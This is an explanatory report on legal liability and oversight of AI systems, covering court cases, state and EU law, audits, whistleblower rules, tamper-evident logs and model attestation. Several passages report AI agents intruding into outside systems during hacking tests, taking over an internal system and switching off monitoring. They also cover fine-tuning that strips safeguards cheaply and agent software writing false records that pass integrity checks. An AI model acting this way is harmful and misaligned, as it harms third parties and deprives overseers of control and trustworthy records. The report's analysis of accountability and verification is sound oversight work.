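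In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision, from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, does not bind other courts. The tribunal also did not consider whether the chatbot's developer should share the cost.

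### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bans the kind of argument Air Canada made. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law changes less than it may seem to. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, and pointed out that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence would remain. A defendant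 can still present evidence about causation, the foreseeability of the harm and the fault of others.

Under AB 316, the developer in the hospital case could not argue that the model had made the mistake on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a confusion over units, which is nearly the same argument, or that the pharmacist should have noticed. By barring the first argument but not the last, the law may make defendants more inclined to blame whoever was supervising the model.

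### When a software supplier acts for its customers

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection allegedly came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue the employers.

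American discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case against Workday continue on that basis. She reasoned that if employers had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday, the company itself, not its AI, could be liable as their agent, even though software did the work.

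Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a supplier that secretly designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they would not have discriminated intentionally, and nobody would be liable unless the supplier could be liable as an agent. But Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024) notes that, according to Lin, a company that sells spreadsheet software is not liable when an employer uses it to sort applicants in a discriminatory way, since the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

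The usual definition of an agent requires the employer to control the agent, but employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers have enough control if they can audit the results, override individual decisions, switch off features or end the contract. These powers may satisfy the legal definition, but an employer that cannot see why the software rejects people has little idea when to use them.

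The 2024 ruling assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, and *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) describes the case as far from a final decision. In 2025 Lin let other applicants over 40 join the age discrimination claim. In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under Californian law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there (Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Workday told ITPro that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control" of the process (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

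The ruling depends on the word "agent" in discrimination law, so it does not directly help the injured children, who could sue the software firm for its own carelessness anyway. But Lin's distinction between making a decision and supplying a tool is useful in both settings. A firm whose product chooses the dose takes on more responsibility than one whose product only prints it.

### When a modifier takes on the developer's duties

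Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, and takes on a developer's duties under the AI Act, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which for a model with systemic risk means a third of 10^25 operations.

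Suppose the hospital's model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. The software firm would become a provider only if its fine-tuning used more than 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning on pharmacy records might use 10^21, one ten-thousandth of that threshold.

The test is easy to apply and spares small firms from duties they could not carry out. But compute is an even worse proxy for danger for modified models than for new ones, because a company can remove a model's safeguards with very little compute. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it comply with harmful requests. Doing the same to a frontier model would use far less compute than the Commission's threshold.

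The Act uses a different test for "high-risk" systems, such as some medical software. A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. This test would be much more likely to cover the software firm.

Both tests concern duties to regulators and do not decide who compensates the patients. Europe's new Product Liability Directive matters more for compensation. It treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. A company that fine-tunes a model could therefore be liable for a defective product even if it has no duties to the Commission as a model provider.

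### Contracts that move the loss

Developers, software firms and deployers can also divide losses by contract, for example through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. Suppose the hospital has promised to indemnify the developer against any claim arising from the hospital's use of the agent. The injured children did not sign that contract, so they can still sue the developer and collect from it, but the developer can then demand the money back from the hospital.

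Suppliers of business software also commonly limit how much a customer can recover from them, often to the fees the customer paid in the previous year. Under such a limit, a hospital that paid $500,000 in fees that year could lose tens of millions of dollars and recover only $500,000 from the developer.

These terms make sense when they put the loss on whoever can prevent it. If the hospital connected the agent to a machine that the developer had told it not to use, the hospital should pay. But a developer with a broad indemnity from every customer has much less reason to fix a fault that only it can fix. Fellows advises employers to check whether they have a right to audit the software, and what indemnities and promises about bias testing their suppliers give. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate, but a veterinary practice will probably have to accept the developer's terms.

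California law protects patients from liability waivers more than it protects business customers. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a patient had given up the right to sue a hospital for negligence. California courts also reject terms that excuse fraud or deliberate injury, but they usually let one company agree to bear the cost of another's ordinary negligence.

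### How a jury divided the blame for a Tesla crash

The best-known American verdict dividing blame between a human operator and the maker of an automated system concerns a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

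In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled and was not a defendant. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that they were watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also objected to the name "Autopilot". Critics have long said the name makes the system sound more capable than it is, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

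Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla owes $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation covers only Tesla's 33% share of the responsibility. For example, the jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, of which Tesla owes $23.1 million. The two victims' losses totaled about $129 million, and the plaintiffs cannot collect McGee's share, about $86 million, from Tesla. McGee's share of the blame did not reduce the punitive damages, because they punish Tesla's own conduct. Tesla therefore owes almost twice the victims' total losses, although it was only one-third responsible.

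Tesla (2025) said that McGee alone caused the crash because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' answer that the jury had enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict. Public reports mentioned no ruling by early December.

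Business groups that support Tesla warn that companies will stop adding safety features if they have to pay when reckless customers misuse them. This concern is fair for features that only help, such as seat belts. But a system that does most of the driving can also make drivers less attentive, so its maker should have to plan for that.

### When one party cannot pay

In the hospital example, where damages are $90 million, suppose the jury clears the software firm because the firm had told the hospital in writing to retest the agent after any change of supplier. The jury finds the developer 50% responsible ($45 million), the hospital 30% ($27 million) and the pharmacist 20% ($18 million). The pharmacist has no insurance and cannot pay.

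If she is an employee, the hospital has to pay her share as well as its own, and the children receive everything. If she is self-employed and the hospital is not vicariously liable for her, what the children receive depends on state law. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the children can collect the full amount from any defendant, which can then ask the others to contribute.

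| Rule | Developer pays | Hospital pays | Children receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $45 million | $27 million | $72 million |
| Joint and several liability, with the gap split 50 to 30 | $56.25 million | $33.75 million | $90 million |
| California's mixed rule, if $30 million is for pain and suffering | $52.5 million | $31.5 million | $84 million |

Florida, where the Tesla crash happened, mostly uses several liability. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering.

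Joint liability is the better rule for AI agents, particularly because developers and deployers choose whom they work with and can insist that they carry insurance. Several liability would spare the developer from paying for somebody else's carelessness, but it would leave the missing $18 million to the injured children, the only people in the example who did nothing wrong. The EU's product directive imposes joint liability where several companies are liable for the same damage.

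Several liability also gives a developer a financial reason to blame the operator. Each extra percentage point of blame that the jury assigns to the pharmacist costs the children $900,000.

### The person who is supposed to catch the mistake

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in the pharmacist's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly take the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

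One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

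People are bad at watching for rare errors in a system that usually works. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Those working without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of events. Those with an aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to point out.

Expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but not enough. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were correct 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. If the hospital's agent makes a mistake on one label in 10,000, the pharmacist will see a mistake about once every 25 shifts, and she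 will learn to trust the agent from the 9,999 correct labels in between.

A human check is therefore a weak safeguard unless somebody has designed the job so that a person can do it. The hospital could give the pharmacist fewer labels to check, highlight unusual doses, or insert false labels to test whether she is paying attention. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

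It is fair to blame an operator who had the information, time and authority to stop the harm and was careless anyway. McGee fits that description fairly well. He could have looked at the road, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. The pharmacist had 72 seconds and no warning that the units had changed. A 20% share seems harsh, and the hospital should bear most of it because it set her workload.

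Operators should still have some responsibility. A pharmacist who approved labels without reading them would endanger patients however good the agent was. But her employer can discipline her and her licensing body can suspend her, so making her personally pay millions of dollars would add little.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are harder to fit into any of these rules. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own machines. The developers cannot monitor, repair or recall these copies.

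A control test would therefore put nearly all the responsibility on whoever modified or used the model. But the developer had complete control until it published the weights, and it knew that publishing them was irreversible. It should be responsible for dangers it could have found and reduced before then. If the published model could already break into computers and a user only removed its refusals, the developer and the user should share liability, because the developer could easily have foreseen this. If the user instead taught the model to hack by training it on new data, most of the responsibility should move to the user.

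The victim may never find the user. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California knew whom to sue because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. Lopez worries about an agent that copies itself to a rented server and no longer belongs to anyone, but acknowledges that nobody has documented one. An anonymous person running an open-weight agent already creates much the same problem, since the developer may be the only defendant the victim can identify.

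Making the developer pay for everything in such cases would compensate more victims, but it would also discourage companies from publishing models at all. Hospitals that want to keep patient records on their own computers would then have fewer models to run there. A better rule would hold the developer fully liable for harm that its careless release helped to cause, even if the user has disappeared, and leave other losses to insurance or a public fund.

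### Anthropic's tests with an outside evaluator

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor Irregular left hacking tests connected to the internet, although Claude had been told they were not. Responsibility is also hard to divide in this case, because either company could easily have prevented the resulting intrusions into three organisations' systems. Irregular could have disconnected the machines, and Anthropic could have checked the connection before the tests began or read the records as they came in.

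If one of the three organisations sued in California, AB 316 would bar both companies from arguing in their defence that Claude had acted autonomously, but each could still blame the other. An indemnity between them might determine who finally paid, but the victim could still sue both. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

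A company is not usually liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor. Anthropic would still be liable for its own mistakes, including any failure to check what it had told Claude. American courts also make an exception for work, such as demolition, that is dangerous without special precautions. A company that hires a contractor for such work can be liable if the contractor fails to take them. Courts have not decided whether hacking tests on AI agents qualify, but the tests should, because the developer chooses to run them and knows more than any contractor about what its model might do with an open internet connection.

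## Auditors and whistleblowers: how a breach comes to light

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July learned of Claude's intrusions only because Anthropic told them. If it had kept quiet, they could hardly have sued. A breach of a safety framework is even harder to detect from outside, because it may not hurt anyone. Often only people inside the company know whether staff skipped a required test or managers overruled a worried team.

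Regulators can demand documents, but they have to know what to ask for, and companies may resist. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of doing so, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Because of these limits, much of the evidence has to come from outside reviewers the company lets in or from its own employees.

### A compliance review step by step

A compliance review checks whether a developer does what its safety framework says. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks.

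The reviewer first has to turn the framework into specific questions that can be answered. For example, a developer might promise to keep a model's safety case (the written argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues divide this commitment into "controls", such as naming two employees to monitor the safety case, keeping a procedure for escalating incidents, and reviewing the main threats every quarter. The reviewer can then mark each control as present or missing. Grading the framework's own sentences takes less work, but the reviewer must then decide what a phrase like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" requires.

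A reviewer's findings depend on what the reviewer has access to. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, organisation charts would show that OpenAI had a committee to advise on the model's safeguards. Approval emails and internal reports would show what the committee read and decided. Interviews might reveal that a member had disagreed. To judge whether the committee was right about the model's autonomy, the reviewer would have to test the model.

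Companies have some reason to be wary of granting outside reviewers this much access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But reviewers more often get too little access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, and that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

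The reviewer must also decide how much evidence is enough. Testing a random sample works well for routine failures. If staff skipped a required sign-off in 5% of cases, a sample of 59 cases would have a 95% chance of including at least one skipped sign-off. Rare events are much harder to find this way. Anthropic's first search found six intrusions in 141,006 test runs, and a reviewer picking runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. A search for rare events therefore has to cover all the records, and even then it can miss some, as Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January.

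*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. It comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system, using several versions of it as a customer would and seeing a little non-public information. A more demanding audit lasts months and draws on internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring. At the highest level, auditors continuously verify the company's conduct and look for active deception. An auditor at the lowest level would have had little chance of learning that OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal system.

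A finding of non-compliance does not by itself stop a release or a training run. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company decide in advance which failures will cause a delay, since managers who choose afterwards will be under pressure to carry on. For the most thorough reviews, they recommend publishing a summary and giving governments and large customers a fuller version in confidence. They also suggest yearly reviews, although staff may behave better when they know one is due. A review after a serious incident would be harder to prepare for.

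The company normally chooses and pays its own reviewer. The big accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and evaluators such as METR understand frontier AI, but each has little expertise in the other's field, so Homewood and colleagues recommend pairing them.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois will be the first state to make such a check compulsory. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit is meant to confirm that companies meet their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The center also reports that the technology industry lobbied hard against the bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

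Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the main conditions for the audit. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" on its website within 30 days of receiving the report.

Each condition leaves a gap. There are no agreed standards yet for auditing a frontier developer, so auditors will have to settle on some by 2028. A ban on financial interests usually covers shares and loans but not the audit fee, so a developer can presumably still pick an auditor it expects to be lenient. And a developer that publishes only a high-level summary can play down a bad result. Still, the audit will create a record that the attorney general can use, which California and New York will not have.

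### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Two people familiar with the negotiations said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

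On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, desks and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers. In the lowest, evaluators such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors.

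| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Agreed questions about the models' behaviour and safeguards |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, data, code and monitoring systems, depending on the question |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | For Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
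| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | For Apollo, employees OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Veto or delay | No veto | May request delays |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each firm will do. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

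Redaction terms matter most when the findings are bad. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions without revealing what was redacted. Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, forbid OpenAI from removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

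Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's description fits a pilot, but the arrangement falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September.

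Neither arrangement is a full compliance review. METR may comment on Anthropic's practices, which could include a breach of its framework, but OpenAI's assessors answer questions about models and safeguards, and may never check whether managers followed the company's rules. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks but admits, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, that the comparison is imperfect. METR can only publish, whereas a bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders.

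### Can an auditor be independent of its client?

An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to pass it. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, earned about $52 million from it in 2000, roughly half for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, put those companies' independent directors in charge of hiring auditors, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

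Those reforms still left clients paying their auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories also hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulates when about 59% did. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

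States could do the same with frontier developers by charging each one a fee and choosing the auditor themselves. The main obstacle is the shortage of qualified auditors. Even an auditor that a developer doesn't pay may depend on it for access. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it hardly needs Anthropic's money, but it does need Anthropic's permission to do its evaluations there. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be allowed back unless the law requires it.

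### A hollow framework is easy to pass

An honest auditor can give a clean report to a company with poor safety practices if the company's framework requires little. For example, if the framework commits the company only to "consider appropriate measures", the auditor will record a pass once the minutes of a meeting show that managers considered some. Customers who see the result may think the auditor found the model safe.

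Homewood and colleagues would let reviewers report that a commitment is too vague to assess, and would require them to list the commitments that need clearer wording. Similarly, financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and investors take that as a warning. But financial auditors measure a company's accounts against rules the company did not write, so the comparison with AI holds only if somebody other than the developer sets at least part of the standard.

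Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would specify the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one, which would write the detailed rules and check compliance. The government would audit the regulators and withdraw the licences of those whose clients did not achieve the results.

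Suppose the government limited intrusions into outside systems to one in a million test runs. One private regulator might require developers to disconnect every test machine from the internet, while another might allow connections under constant monitoring. A developer could choose its regulator but could not write its own rules. The regulators would have a commercial reason to find cheaper methods that worked.

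This addresses hollow frameworks better than it addresses dependence, because the regulators would compete for business from the companies they police. Credit rating agencies competed in a similar way before 2008 and gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The government would therefore have to check the regulators carefully. For catastrophes, it would have to judge them by near misses, such as escaped agents, because it cannot simply count results.

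The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators are the nearest equivalent before Congress, although they would not write the rules. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says outside auditing is one of the few ideas that both large developers and safety advocates support (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### What the law protects employees for

Auditors mostly see what a company shows them, but an employee may know what it left out. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, so they were of little use when most dangerous AI work was legal. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that OpenAI backed down because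 of press coverage, and that the law offered him little protection.

S.B. 53 protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. S.B. 1047 would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to S.B. 53 narrowed who qualifies.

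The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. They can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators or the public.

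An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the developer's action. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. This demanding standard matters because employers rarely write down that they are retaliating. A court can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and can make the developer pay a successful employee's legal fees.

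Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The channel's value depends partly on who runs it. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for running its channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

California's general whistleblower law still covers staff outside the safety teams, since it protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a manager. S.B. 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its framework, so an accountant who reports such a breach, for example, should be protected too. The accountant would have less protection for reporting a danger that doesn't involve lawbreaking.

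Illinois's law will add what Davis Wright Tremaine calls "enhanced internal whistleblower reporting obligations", and Morrison Foerster says it creates confidential channels for employees.

At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September. It was still pending in early November.

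### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company says they broke its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI said in a statement that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

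The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, says he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He believes he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he was accused of talking too much to outside safety groups, and denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says she was dismissed for opening an executive's email, using access that she had once needed for work and that IT had never removed.

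The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* describes a later press report that OpenAI had been investigating a leak about Astra's design and found disappearing messages on the researchers' phones. The researchers deny being the source. OpenAI alleges a "pattern of misconduct" but has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

Korbak would probably count as a covered employee under S.B. 53. His public posts would not count as protected reports, and neither would his conversations with METR, because METR is not on the Act's list of recipients. His internal warnings might qualify, since managers are on the list, but he would have to show that they described a specific and substantial danger, not just a worrying trend in research.

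If a court accepted that, and found that the warnings had contributed to Korbak's dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. Records of a serious violation, and of similar treatment of other employees, might be enough, but a general reference to a breach of trust would not. OpenAI's best defence could therefore be that Korbak had spoken improperly to the organisation OpenAI had invited to investigate.

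California's suit against OpenAI also alleges that the company discouraged employees from speaking up. OpenAI had said in October that it actively encourages debate about safety. Even if the state proves this discouragement, it may not breach S.B. 53's whistleblower rules, which forbid retaliation and restrictive policies or contracts but not an unwelcoming culture. It could still help explain why the warnings before the Hugging Face attack did not stop the tests. The dismissals came almost three months later, so they cannot explain it.

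Wang fears that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The employee therefore cannot raise a complaint about OpenAI with Apollo in confidence. Legislators could fix this by adding outside auditors to the list of people whom employees may tell, and by banning terms that require an auditor to reveal who came forward.

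## Technical means of checking and enforcing compliance

Auditors have to rely mostly on a developer's own records to find out when it restarted a dangerous test. Technical tools can make those records harder to falsify. They can also confirm facts that a company would otherwise only assert, such as which model its customers are using. Most of these tools only give regulators information, but a few could stop a training run or switch off a model.

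### Logs that expose later edits

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a different one. In a tamper-evident log, software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose a developer kept this log of a test that went wrong (the fingerprints are invented, and real ones are much longer):

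| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 July: agents take over an internal system | none | 8c41 |
| 2 | 7 July: tests resume | 8c41 | e07b |
| 3 | 8 July: an agent reaches the internet | e07b | 35da |

Somebody later changes the second entry to "7 July: tests resume after a safety review". The new text produces the fingerprint 91f6, but the third entry still contains e07b, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the break. If the company also recalculated the third entry, the log's final fingerprint would no longer be 35da. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest fingerprint kept elsewhere. A regulator that received 35da on 8 July could therefore detect a change to any of the three entries.

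Hashing takes almost no computation, and the technique is old. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on digital timestamps, and notes that a related design already runs at internet scale in Certificate Transparency, the public logs of certificates that websites use to prove their identity. By contrast, *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 programs for running AI agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the program itself.

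The chain also cannot reveal that a record was incomplete or false when it was written. Dai and colleagues gave one agent program a hash chain and then made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody had changed the records after the program wrote them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accidentally left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model.

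The remedy is a second record that the agent's software does not write. Dai and colleagues separately logged the traffic between the software and the model. In one set of tests, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. For a hacking test, the second record could come from a gateway that all internet traffic must pass through. Agents must not be able to control that gateway. This is a concern because OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had been able to switch off monitoring.

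Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that confirming a claim takes more evidence than refuting it. Suppose a company says that a person approves every email its agent sends. A single sent email that is missing from a complete list of approvals refutes this claim. Confirming it requires an independent record of every email sent. The agent's own log is not enough, however well the company seals it. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But Zhao points out that the Act does not specify which records would confirm or refute a particular claim.

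### Is the deployed model the one that passed the tests?

The February 2026 dispute over Google's Deep Think was partly about which model it was running. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that behavioural tests, such as asking the model questions, cannot verify that a company is serving the version it promised.

Attestation is a better method. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to read or change. The processor calculates a hash of whatever software it loads there and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that links a test to a deployed model:

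1. The developer loads its encrypted model into a sealed environment, and the auditor loads the encrypted test.
2. The environment runs the test. It then signs a statement containing the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, and publishes the statement in a public log.
3. The developer loads the model into another sealed environment to serve customers. If the model's hash does not match the published one, the environment refuses to run it.
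4. A customer's software checks the signature and the hashes before sending a question, and gets a signed statement with the answer.

The auditor tests the model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. A regulator could do the customer's check itself, at any time and without warning.

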